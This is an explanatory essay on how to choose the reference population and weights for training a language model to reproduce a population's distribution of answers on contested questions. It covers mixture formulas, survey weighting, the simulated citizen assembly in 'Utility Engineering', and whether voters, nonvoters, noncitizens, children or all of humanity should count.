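# Choosing the reference population and weights for a distributional value target

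## What a distributional value target is and what has to be chosen

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a given text. Part of its training determines how it answers questions people disagree about, such as whether to raise the minimum wage or when a lie is acceptable. The developer usually trains it toward a *point target*, which is one preferred answer, ranking or utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) for each question. Under a *distributional value target*, the model is instead trained to give each answer as often as a stated population does. The *reference population* is the set of people whose answers define the distribution, and the *weights* are numbers summing to one that set how much each person or group counts.

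*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% wider access to education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A developer with a point target picks one option, perhaps the most popular, and trains the model to give it every time. With a distributional target, if a thousand users asked the question in separate conversations, about 550 would be told "a higher minimum wage" and about 100 "lower taxes on the wealthy". The answers vary across conversations, so a user who asks once sees only one of them.

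The usual vocabulary comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in its response. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population *G* if, for a given prompt *x*, it is "as likely to provide response y as the reference population G". The distributional definition therefore requires choosing a population and knowing what percentage of it would give each answer, whereas an Overton model needs a list of reasonable answers.

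Sorensen and colleagues have mostly descriptive applications in mind for the distributional kind, such as piloting a survey or simulating a population. Using the same percentages as a model's values is a further step, because a model can predict accurately that 10% of a public wants lower taxes on the wealthy without recommending lower taxes to a tenth of its users. Much of the experimental work measures prediction, so it helps show whether developers can hit a distributional target, but not whether they should aim at one.

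### Groups, weights and the mixture

A population's distribution is a weighted average of the distributions of its parts:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *y* is one possible answer. The index *i* runs over the groups, or over individuals if the data are detailed enough. The share of group *i* that gives answer *y* is *p<sub>i</sub>(y|x)*, and the group's weight is *w<sub>i</sub>*. The resulting target, *p(y|x)*, is how often the model should give answer *y*. According to Wu and Bodhwani's survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the formula gives the true frequency of each answer only if the groups do not overlap, together cover everyone, and have weights equal to their shares of the population. With other weights, the mixture generally describes a population in which some groups are larger or smaller than they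 really are.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate their definitions with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose the city has three districts with fixed opinions (the figures are invented):

| | Share of residents | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 60% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Suburbs | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Outlying villages | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
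| **Target, weighted by residents** | | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| **Target, districts weighted equally** | | 37% | 23% | 40% |

The 52% comes from 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1. Between the last two rows, the most common answer changes from expanding broadly to leaving the streets as they are, even though nobody in the city changes their mind.

Equal weights also depend on where someone draws the boundaries, as Wu and Bodhwani warn. If the villages are split into a northern and a southern district with identical opinions, and each of the four districts gets a quarter of the weight, "Keep current access" rises from 40% to 50%. Weighting by residents avoids this problem, because the two village districts would carry 5% each, for the same total of 10%. This is an advantage of headcounts, but it does not answer someone who thinks the villages deserve more say than their share of the population.

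*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies three ways of weighting demographic groups to real survey questions. Its method prompts a language model to answer as members of many groups, then combines the answers by population share, equally, or with extra influence for small groups. The paper describes these rules as different assumptions about representation. Even the population shares involve some guesswork, because public statistics often give the proportion of women and the proportion of each religion but not the proportion of women within each religion. The method therefore multiplies the separate proportions as if they were independent.

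Equal weighting came closest to the actual survey results overall, by a small margin. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the model's errors, which were larger for the groups with more weight. The result is therefore some evidence of where that model goes wrong, but no reason to think that groups ought to count equally.

To measure how far apart two distributions are, researchers often use the *total variation distance*: the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of answers. With a list of options, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

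$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which respondents split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0. The distance is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. Even at a distance of 0.1, the model never gives an answer that one in ten respondents chose. In the city example, the two targets are 0.17 apart, so moving from one to the other changes at least 17 answers in every 100.

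A distance of zero can also mislead. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of an option and the other 20% in favour. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the combined 50/50 split, but its estimate for each group is off by 0.6.

"Weight" also has a second meaning, easily confused with the *w<sub>i</sub>* above. A *survey weight* is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Pollsters use it to correct for a sample whose makeup differs from the population's. Suppose half of a country's adults have a degree, but graduates make up three quarters of the respondents. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, and each nongraduate gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2. If 40% of graduates and 60% of nongraduates favour a policy, support is 45% in the raw sample and 50% after weighting.

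Real surveys apply several corrections in sequence. According to a Colorado State University teaching page, the Pew Research Center weighted one wave of a US poll by starting with each person's chance of selection, adjusting for people who did not respond, matching the sample to benchmarks such as age, education, race, region and party, and trimming the most extreme weights.

Weighting corrects the sample only if the nongraduates who answered think like those who did not. Pew Research Center cites two studies of online opt-in samples in which demographic weighting barely reduced the bias in many cases and made it worse in some. Choosing survey weights is thus a measurement problem, with better and worse answers. How much each group *should* count is a separate decision that can't be settled with census benchmarks.

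### Training a model toward the shares

Training works by pushing down a number called the loss. The standard loss for language models, cross-entropy, already has its minimum at the population's shares. Write *p<sub>c</sub>* for the share of the population that gives answer *c* and *q<sub>c</sub>* for the model's probability of giving it. Then

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

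The term *H(p)* depends only on the population, so training cannot change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when *q* = *p*. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, a model that matches these shares has a loss of about 0.90. A model that exaggerates the majority, at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, has a loss of 1.00. A nearly certain model, at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has a loss of 1.85, because the logarithm heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to an answer that people do give.

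Researchers call the full set of shares a *soft label* and the majority answer alone a *hard label*. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on each kind of label, using three data sets in which human annotators disagreed about the logic of sentences, politeness and ambiguous photographs. On average, the classifiers trained on soft labels diverged 32% less from the annotators' distribution than those trained on hard labels, and they were no less accurate.

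A developer can train a model toward the shares without computing them. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that a model trained on one randomly drawn answer at a time, treated as if it were correct, has the same expected loss as one trained on the shares themselves. Each drawn answer pulls the model's probabilities toward that answer, and on average the pulls cancel only when the probabilities match the shares. Whoever assembles the training answers therefore chooses the weights, even if they would rather not. If graduates supply three quarters of the answers and nobody corrects for it, graduates carry three quarters of the weight.

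In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training procedure that explicitly aimed at a population's distribution, but several now exist. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on the answers of US subpopulations to more than 3,000 survey questions. They measured the gap between model and public with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart answers lie on a scale. On questions outside the training set, one model's gap was 0.173 with the best prompt and 0.106 after fine-tuning. Resampling the human respondents produced a gap of 0.031, so the model was still well short of a perfect match.

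In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found something similar with a much smaller model and questions from Pew. One of them asks how high a priority more spending on education should be, and the public splits 53.8/34.0/8.2/3.9 from "top priority" to "should not be done". Training reduced the mean gap on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. As a side effect, a model that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost much of its creative ability. These models are weaker than today's leading ones, and the exact figures will date. It will still be true that the mathematics guarantees where the optimum lies, but only experiments can show how close a model gets to it on questions that no pollster has asked.

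Other training methods can start from a whole population's preferences and end up with something close to a point target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Slocum and colleagues show that when a share *p* of raters prefers response *y*, the best policy under this method gives *y* with probability proportional to

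$$\pi_{ref}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

where *π<sub>ref</sub>(y)* is the model's probability of giving *y* before this stage and *β* is a setting that limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the formula raises each share to the tenth power. If the model starts out indifferent, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative panel and still produce a model that almost never gives the minority's answer. Slocum and colleagues propose a separate setting for diversity, and at one value of it the exponent disappears and the proportions return, adjusted by the model's starting probabilities.

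### Choices that come before training

Before training begins, a developer therefore has to decide who belongs to the reference population, how to obtain their answers, how much weight to give each answer, and whether the finished model samples from the distribution or always gives its most common answer.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that measured shares depend on the wording of a question, the order of the options, and when and where people answer. In comparisons between countries, an effect of translation can also look like a difference in values. Respondents cannot choose a view that the questionnaire leaves out. Some researchers don't survey people at all. The experiment in *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, took its shares from a simulated citizen assembly.

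Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended requests, it is unclear whether any frequency data exist. People rarely phrase requests to an assistant as multiple-choice polls, so in practice the model would have to extrapolate much of any distributional target from the questions pollsters did ask.

The choice between sampling and giving the most common answer changes how much the weights matter. Taking the most common answer turns the distribution back into a point target, so a small disagreement about weights changes either every answer or none. In the city example, switching from counting residents to counting districts equally changes about 17 in 100 answers from a model that samples. The same switch changes every answer from a model that always gives the most common one, from "expand broadly" to "keep current access", though it might have changed none if opinions in the villages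 had been slightly different.

Sampling has the same form as a random ballot, which draws one person at random, by weight, and follows that person's stated first choice. One drawback is that the same user can ask twice and get opposite advice. Sorensen and colleagues say that this randomness is unwelcome where a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour, and that distributional pluralism may not be desirable in customer support, for example. They also worry that the model would voice harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and suggest restricting it to a window of reasonable answers. That may well be necessary, but whoever sets the window changes the population's distribution by adding a judgment that the population did not make.

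The remaining choice is who belongs to the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who would make up the target distribution for a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and leave the question open. Asking the population to decide is circular, because someone must first say who gets to vote.

Wu and Bodhwani include the same question in their classification. They separate the objective of a pluralism claim (Overton, steerable or distributional) from its *human reference*, the people whose judgments define success. A claim that leaves out the human reference is incomplete, because a model can match a national average without matching any age group in that nation.

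Their survey covers work public by October 14, 2026, and shows which references researchers have used. Of 70 works, 29 stated both an objective and an empirical human reference clearly enough to classify. Some of these pursued more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

| Objective | Whole population, undivided | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
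| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| **Total** | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

The totals are a rough guide to the field, because each work was coded only once and the works came from a single search protocol. A representative sample of one country counts as an undivided population. The "Country or region" column covers work that makes geography an explicit condition or comparison, such as having a model answer once for Japan and again for Germany.

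That makes the ten distributional entries in the country column a weaker precedent than they seem. A researcher who matches countries one at a time doesn't have to decide how much weight to give Japan relative to Germany, but a developer who wants a single distribution for every user does. The exception is when the reference population is one country's public, which pollsters already know how to measure.

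## A national population: residents, voters and nonvoters

A developer who picks one country's public as the reference population can rely on that country's laws to define who is a citizen and who may vote, and on its courts to decide doubtful cases. The rules may be unfair, but they existed long before anyone thought of using them to train a model, so the developer did not draw the boundary to get a result it liked. This is a good reply to the worry that a population cannot vote on its own membership.

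People within a country also have to live with the effects of one another's opinions. Those who want higher taxes and those who want lower taxes are subject to the same tax code, and they settle the disagreement by holding an election, accepting the result and trying again next time. If a model's answers shift opinion about taxes, most of the people affected belong to the public whose opinions set the target. They can respond through their national legislature, which can summon a developer's executives or regulate the model, whereas humanity as a whole has no comparable body.

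A national public is also easier to measure than any larger population. Censuses count a country's residents by age, sex and region, and pollsters have asked samples of them the same questions for decades.

Nationality seems to matter for values too, although researchers disagree about how much. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten commercial language models with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. Country explained about as much of the variation in how closely the models matched each respondent as 15 social and demographic variables combined, including education, income and religion. This result concerns the models' fit and is only indirect evidence about values. In the older literature that Wightman and colleagues review, Akaliyski and coauthors defend nations as powerful cultural units, while Fischer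 and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. If Fischer and Schwartz are right, no single answer could represent a national public, which is a problem for a point target, but a distributional target could still work because it keeps the variation.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a language model from the Swiss AI Initiative that uses a national reference, though not a distribution. For controversial topics, the developers wrote a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and federalism, and used a second model to score answers by how well they followed it. They then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. An average of 97.3% agreed, excluding neutral answers. Few people anywhere oppose preventing harm or using verified facts, but they start to disagree when someone has to apply "preventing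 harm" to assisted suicide. In such cases, a distribution would differ from a charter. The developers surveyed residents and not just citizens, and more than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are not citizens.

### Election results as a default

Dan Hendrycks co-wrote *Utility Engineering* and directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit. In February 2025 he told WIRED that election results would be a reasonable default for steering the views of AI models until models can adapt to each user. He thought a model might lean slightly toward Donald Trump, because Trump had just won the popular vote, but he did not want it to side with Trump on everything.

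Far more people take part in an election than in a survey, and nobody at the company can adjust the result. But voters answer only one question, while a model has to answer thousands. To turn votes into a target for, say, the minimum wage, a developer would need to survey each candidate's supporters and weight their answers by the candidate's share of the vote.

Using vote shares still requires a choice between the popular vote and the Electoral College. Trump won 49.7% of the popular vote but 312 of the 538 electoral votes, or 58%. The popular vote weights each voter equally. The Electoral College gives small states more votes than their populations warrant, and usually all of a state's votes go to one candidate, but it is the procedure that decides who becomes president. A developer that appeals to the country's existing way of settling disagreements would need to explain its choice if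 it used the popular vote instead.

Election results also change quickly. In the midterms of November 2026, Democrats won about 56% of the vote for the House of Representatives and Republicans 42%, the widest margin for either party in 50 years (Montanaro and Conley, 2026, *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*). Two years earlier, Republicans had won the House vote by about 3 points, according to Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of those who stayed home* (2025), an analysis of a large academic survey. Between the two elections, about 8.5 points of weight would have moved from Republican to Democratic voters. If 80% of Democratic voters and 20% of Republican voters support some policy, a model with the distributional target would recommend it about 5 more times in every 100, while a model that always sided with the winning party would have reversed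 its answer.

Even the smaller change may be wrong, depending on what the voters were reacting to. King (2026), in *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*, names the cost of living and the war with Iran as the main causes of the result. Voters can punish a government over prices without changing their moral views. The electorate also changes from one election to the next. Turnout was 66% and 64% in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 but only 50% and 46% in the midterms of 2018 and 2022, according to Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025) in *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, a Pew Research Center report. A target that followed every national election would therefore reflect a larger public in presidential years and a smaller one in midterm years. Averaging over several elections would help with both problems, but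 the target would then respond slowly when opinion really does change.

### The simulated citizen assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues also took the US public as their reference population, but represented it with a citizens' assembly of simulated citizens. In a real citizens' assembly, organisers select people by lot to deliberate on a public question.

The team began with 373 possible outcomes, each described in about a sentence. Some were personal, such as receiving a kayak, and others political, such as a national carbon tax. They paired these to make 12,746 questions about which outcome is preferable. For each question they drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Each profile gave a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then added a party, Democrat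 or Republican with equal probability, and prompted a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to vote as that person. If four of the six simulated citizens preferred the first outcome, the target for that question was 67% to 33%.

They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, toward these shares on 10,196 of the questions with cross-entropy loss. A second loss term penalised changes to the model's internal states on ordinary text, to preserve its general abilities. On the other 2,550 questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell visibly.

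The experiment shows that a modest amount of training can shift a model's preferences toward those of a chosen group. It is weaker evidence that the model learned the group's distribution, because the test compared only majorities. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% without ever expressing the minority's view. The test questions were also fairly close to the training questions, since each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average and most test questions therefore put familiar outcomes into new pairs.

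The simulation's settings strongly affect whose values count. Only Americans vote, even on outcomes in other countries, such as Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems. Every voter belongs to a party, so independents are left out. In Good Authority's data, 39% of people who did not vote in 2024 called themselves Democrats and 37% called themselves Republicans, while about a quarter chose neither.

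An even split between the parties is close to the truth if independents who lean toward a party count as its members. Hartig and colleagues put voters at 51% Republican and 48% Democratic on that basis, and nonvoters at 45% Republican and 48% Democratic. But the simulation assigns party by a coin toss that ignores the rest of the profile, so it can get the national total about right and still get the groups within it wrong. A simulated Black citizen is as likely to be a Republican as a simulated white farmer, whereas in 2024 Black voters backed Kamala Harris by 83% to 15% and rural voters backed Trump by 69% to 29%.

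The prompt also instructs simulated Democrats to "not assume far left ideologies" and simulated Republicans to "not assume moderate ideologies". Both instructions push the assembly to the right. They may be a sensible correction for a model that leans left by default, but someone had to judge how large to make the correction, and census data can't determine that.

Then there is the number of votes. When *n* people vote independently and a share *p* of the public prefers the first outcome, the standard error of the measured share is

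$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{6}} \approx 0.20$$

for six people and an evenly divided public. The measured share is typically off by about 20 percentage points. Six such voters split 3–3 only 31% of the time, and 22% of the time they split 5–1 or 6–0. If 60% of the public prefers the first outcome, a majority of the six will prefer the second 18% of the time, and another 28% of the time they will tie.

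Random errors like these do less damage than they seem to, since much of the noise cancels over thousands of questions. Bias doesn't cancel this way, because all six votes come from one language model and share its mistakes, and adding more votes from that model wouldn't remove them. These mistakes can be large. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found that simulated Koreans differed from national surveys by 23 to 31 points on average, depending on the model. The simulated citizens in *Utility Engineering* also vote separately, without hearing evidence or one another's arguments, so the experiment leaves out the deliberation that gives real assemblies much of their claim to authority.

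Asking real people is slower but feasible. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a study of 1,789 US adults, with at least 100 at each of five points on a scale of political identity. The researchers inferred each person's values from their choices between principles for AI, and used political identity only to analyse the results. Half of the participants finished in under 14 minutes. Everyone saw each pair of principles twice, in opposite orders, and picked the same one both times in about 79% of cases. People took longer over the remaining pairs, which is consistent with indifference. An assembly whose members must choose one of two outcomes cannot record such indifference.

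The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* describes the assembly as "a representative group of individuals", although no people took part in it. The newsletter more fairly calls the question of whose values to encode a critical open problem, since the experiment does not settle it.

### Four populations within one country

"The American public" can mean at least four groups of people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025) reports that 154 million people, or 65.3% of voting-age citizens, voted in 2024, which implies about 236 million voting-age citizens. The Bureau's general population estimates for the same year are about 267 million adults and 340 million people in all.

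| Population | Approximate size in 2024 | Main group that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 154 million | |
| Voting-age citizens | 236 million | Nonvoters |
| Adult residents | 267 million | Noncitizens |
| All residents | 340 million | Children |

The sizes are not exactly comparable, because the first two leave out people in prisons, nursing homes and the armed forces. Still, voters are only about 45% of the country's residents.

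Eligible voters differ slightly from voting-age citizens. The University of Florida Election Lab's *2024 General Election Turnout* estimates their number by starting with all adult residents, subtracting noncitizens and people whom state law bars because of a felony conviction, and adding eligible citizens who live overseas. The estimate may therefore count an American in Paris but not a French engineer in Chicago. If living under the same laws is the reason to prefer a national public, the engineer has a stronger claim to be included.

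Suppose a population with distribution *P* is widened to include a new group with distribution *Q*, which makes up a share *s* of the enlarged population. The total variation distance between the old and new targets is then *s* × *TV(P,Q)*, so the target changes a lot only if the new group is a large share of the population and its distribution is very different from *P*.

### How much nonvoters change the result

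Nonvoters are large enough to matter. Hartig and colleagues interviewed 8,942 citizens after the 2024 election and looked for their names in commercial databases of official turnout records. They counted someone as a voter only if the person claimed to have voted and a record confirmed it, and they asked everyone else whom they would have supported. With turnout at 64%, the results combine as follows:

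| | Share of eligible people | Trump | Harris | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 64% | 49.7% | 48.2% | 2.1% |
| Nonvoters | 36% | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| **Everyone eligible** | 100% | 47.6% | 45.2% | 7.1% |

If everyone had voted, Trump would have won by about 48 to 45, as KPBS (2025) also reported from Pew's data. His share is 0.64 × 49.7 + 0.36 × 44, and his lead would have grown from 1.5 points to 2.4. The distance between the voters' distribution and everyone's is 5 points, and "other or no answer" is the only category with a larger share among everyone than among voters.

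The figure for nonvoters is less certain than the one for voters, which comes from the official count. The survey included only 1,842 nonvoters. The margin of error is 2.8 points on each candidate's share and larger on the gap between them, so Trump's 4-point lead could easily be a tie. Good Authority reports that a second survey, the Cooperative Election Study, also found nonvoters favoring Trump 44 to 40.

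In 2020, by contrast, Hartig and colleagues found that nonvoters preferred Joe Biden to Trump by 11 points (46% to 35%). Biden won the actual vote by 4.5 points on a turnout of 66%, so if everyone eligible had voted, he would have led by about 6.7. But the Cooperative Election Study put his lead among nonvoters at only 5 points, which would have made the overall margin 4.7, almost unchanged. For that election, the choice between two reputable surveys affects the margin about as much as the choice between counting only voters and counting everyone eligible.

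Nonvoters' political lean also depends on the question. In Pew's 2024 data, they favoured Trump but leaned slightly toward the Democratic Party. In Good Authority's data, they favoured Democratic candidates for the House by 50% to 48%. The Nation (2025) cites work by the political scientist Jake Grumbach and coauthors showing that more nonvoters were Democrats than Republicans. Trump could still have led among them, since some people dislike the candidate of the party they identify with. A developer who adjusts a target for nonvoters using only their presidential preference could therefore move it in the wrong direction on other questions.

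Voters and nonvoters could also be further apart than their presidential preferences suggest on questions where age or religion divides people more than party does, such as abortion or drug use. Hartig and colleagues found that people under 30 made up 30% of nonvoters but 15% of voters, and that 48% of nonvoters had no education beyond high school, compared with 28% of voters. PRRI reported in *Breaking Down the Differences Between Voters and Non-Voters in the 2024 Election* that 17% of voters were white evangelical Protestants and 24% had no religious affiliation, compared with 9% and 31% of nonvoters.

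Evidence from compulsory voting shows how much adding nonvoters can change the vote. Australian states made voting compulsory at different dates in the early twentieth century. The political scientist Anthony Fowler used these differences in timing in a 2013 study to estimate that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10. *Generative AI voting* (2024) similarly reports that, in simulated votes on competing projects, removing people with low engagement, low trust or weak digital skills changed some of the winning projects.

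The American figures for 2024 are thus no guarantee that voters can represent everyone. Compulsory voting is one remedy for unequal turnout in elections, but a developer can more easily survey nonvoters and give them their full share of the weight.

### What an abstention means

Some people object that nonvoters have given up their claim to count. The strength of this objection depends on why they did not vote. If they did not mind who won, leaving them out seems to lose little, and including them might only add guesses. Some evidence suggests such indifference. USAFacts' *Why don't people vote?* summarises Census Bureau data on people who were registered to vote in 2024 but did not. Of these, 20% gave lack of interest as their reason, up from 11% in 2004, and another 18% said they were too busy.

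Nonvoters are also less likely to give pollsters an opinion. In a survey described in the Partnership for Public Service's *Nonvoters are less trusting of the federal government than voters*, 32% of self-described nonvoters did not know whether they supported the Trump administration's changes to the federal government, compared with 4% of voters.

How a developer handles "don't know" answers affects the weights. If they count as answers, nonvoters keep their 36% of the weight, and about 14% of the whole target is "don't know". If the developer drops them, which is common in survey analysis, 68% of nonvoters and 96% of voters remain, and nonvoters' share of the weight on that question falls by more than a fifth, to about 28%.

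Another argument is that eligible people who abstained consented to let voters decide for them, so the developer should treat them as if they had voted in the same proportions as those who did. This gives the same target as leaving them out. The argument has some force for elections, since everyone knows that an election will produce a government whether or not they take part. It does not carry over well to a model's values. Nobody who skipped the 2024 election could have known that a developer might later use the result to decide what a chatbot recommends, so they could not have consented to that use.

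Abstention can also be a protest. In the Census data, 15% of registered nonvoters disliked the candidates or the issues. In *The 2024 Election*, Davis attributes nonvoting to growing dissatisfaction with parties and the political system, and cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans had little or no confidence in that system. Dissatisfaction cannot be the whole explanation, because far fewer than 63% stayed home, so many dissatisfied people must have voted. But when people do abstain out of dissatisfaction, a faithful target needs an answer such as "neither". In Pew's survey on the 2024 election, 13% of nonvoters would have backed someone other than Trump or Harris, compared with 2% of voters.

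Other people don't vote because something prevents them. Illness or disability kept 12% of registered nonvoters away. More than a quarter of voting-age citizens were not registered, and some states bar people with felony convictions. Unequal turnout also persists across elections. In Hartig and colleagues' data on the national elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024, 41% of Hispanic citizens had not voted in any of the three, compared with 20% of white citizens. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% had voted in all three, compared with 16% of those aged 22 to 29. If a developer counts only voters, the target will reproduce these gaps.

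Nobody can reliably sort 80 million nonvoters among these explanations. The Census Bureau's list of reasons covers only registered nonvoters, who are less than a quarter of the total. A developer does not have to sort them, because not voting in one election is poor evidence of indifference to other questions. Someone who found the 2024 candidates uninteresting may still have firm views about when doctors should end life support, and the developer can ask about that directly in a survey, with "don't know" as an option. Adult citizens are therefore a better reference population than voters, unless the developer's whole case rests on using an official result.

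### Noncitizens and children

Whether a national public should include noncitizens depends on the argument for using one. Noncitizens obey the same laws and pay the same taxes as their neighbours, often for decades, so the argument from shared institutions supports including them. But they cannot vote in national elections, so a developer who counts them can no longer rely on the argument from an existing procedure and claim to have simply adopted the electorate that the law defines.

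US law defines the population in two ways. Only citizens vote for members of the House, but the Constitution distributes House seats among the states by counting all residents, including noncitizens and children. A developer could use either rule and say that it followed the country's own practice. Large surveys also differ. As Wightman and colleagues note, the European Social Survey aims to cover everyone aged 15 and over who lives in a private household, whatever their citizenship.

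On many questions, including noncitizens may barely change the target. They make up roughly 8% of US adults, so including them can move it by at most about 8 points, and only if they share no answers with everyone else. The nearest group with good voting data is naturalised citizens, who voted 51% to 47% for Harris in 2024, according to Hartig and colleagues. If noncitizens had the same preferences, which is far from certain, adding them to the voters' distribution at 8% of the weight would move it by about 0.2 points. The difference could be much larger on immigration policy, where noncitizens have the most at stake, and a small average effect across questions could hide this.

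Children are a larger group, at more than a fifth of US residents, and a harder case. Six-year-olds have interests but can't give usable answers to most survey questions. Parents could answer for them, as in Demeny voting, a proposal named after the demographer Paul Demeny in which parents cast extra votes on behalf of their children. Applied to a value target, this would give a single parent of two children three times the weight of a childless adult. It is hard to tell whether the extra answers would reflect the children's interests or just repeat the parent's opinions. Another option is to lower the age limit to 15 or 16, ages at which surveys already work. This would still leave out younger children but would include more people who can speak for themselves.

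### People who do not answer surveys

Everyone in the reference population nominally has a weight, but a developer can only use the answers it gets. For the 2024 study, 91% of the panel members Pew invited took part. After accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later left it, the response rate was 3%.

With a 3% response rate, we can learn almost nothing about the population's views from the answers alone. If 60% of respondents support a policy, true support could be anywhere from 1.8%, if every nonrespondent opposes it, to 98.8%, if every nonrespondent supports it. Any narrower estimate depends on the assumption behind all survey weighting, that respondents hold similar views to nonrespondents with similar characteristics.

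That assumption can rarely be checked, but official records show who voted, and it fails for turnout. Nonvoters were 36% of eligible people but 21% of Hartig and colleagues' respondents. To correct for this alone, each nonvoter needs a survey weight of about 1.7 (0.36/0.21) and each voter about 0.8 (0.64/0.79). After the usual adjustments for demographics and party, the researchers weighted the sample to match the official turnout and popular vote exactly.

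That last step makes the survey more useful, but because of it, the survey's agreement with the election result is no evidence that it is accurate on other questions. There is no official result to match for nonvoters' preferences. The nonvoters in the sample are willing to take two or three surveys a month, and they may have more in common with voters than with the nonvoters who ignored Pew's letters.

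Other people are never invited to take surveys, or can't take them in the languages offered. Pew interviews in English and Spanish, so its estimates for Asian Americans describe only English speakers. It also leaves out people in prisons and nursing homes. A developer can reach more people by adding languages, interviewing in person and paying respondents more. For the people it still misses, it must either impute answers from similar people or acknowledge that the target describes only the part of the public that answers surveys.

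### Users in other countries

Much of the case for a national public does not apply to users abroad. An Indian user of an American model cannot vote in US elections or complain to a member of Congress, and does not live under US law. If the model answers questions about gun ownership or the death penalty in proportion to American opinion, the shared institutions that justify this to Americans give the Indian user no reason to accept it.

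One reply is that products have always carried the assumptions of the countries that made them, and that foreign customers can buy something else. This is reasonable for films but less convincing for a general-purpose assistant when only a few companies make the best ones, and it does not apply to people whose employer, school or government chose the model for them.

A better reply is to give each country its own target, so that the model uses Indian shares in India and American shares in the United States. This keeps most of the advantages of a national population. A single-country model such as the Swiss one raises the problem only when foreigners use it. For a global model, the developer would need good survey data from every country and a rule for people who live abroad. It would also have to decide whether to trust survey results from countries where the government punishes dissent.

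Separate national targets also work poorly for questions whose consequences cross borders, such as how fast to cut carbon emissions. An American distribution leaves out the Bangladeshis whom rising seas will displace, while a Bangladeshi distribution leaves out the Americans who would have to change how they heat their homes. Giving users their own country's answer does not settle how much weight each group's views should get when the question affects both.

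## The world's population: weighting by person or by country

A single target for questions such as how fast to cut carbon emissions needs a reference population that includes everyone with a stake in the answer. The broadest such population among people now alive is all of humanity. People in almost every country use the leading models, and many who never use one are affected when a foreign employer or aid agency does. Nationality is also morally arbitrary because nobody earns their place of birth. It is hard to see why someone born in Bangladesh should have less say over a shared technology than someone born in the United States.

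*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three more reasons to look beyond the principles of any one society. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people there. Societies with decent but different moralities also come into conflict, and AI systems could reproduce that conflict if each followed its own society's morality. Finally, AI may be as hard to divide into national versions as the internet has been.

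The last reason is weak for chatbots, because a developer can vary a model's answers by country with a short instruction, but it is stronger for systems that act across borders. The first reason supports a worldwide limit on what AI may do, such as respect for human rights, more than it supports a worldwide distribution, because a distribution over all of humanity would still include everyone who supports the oppressive practice.

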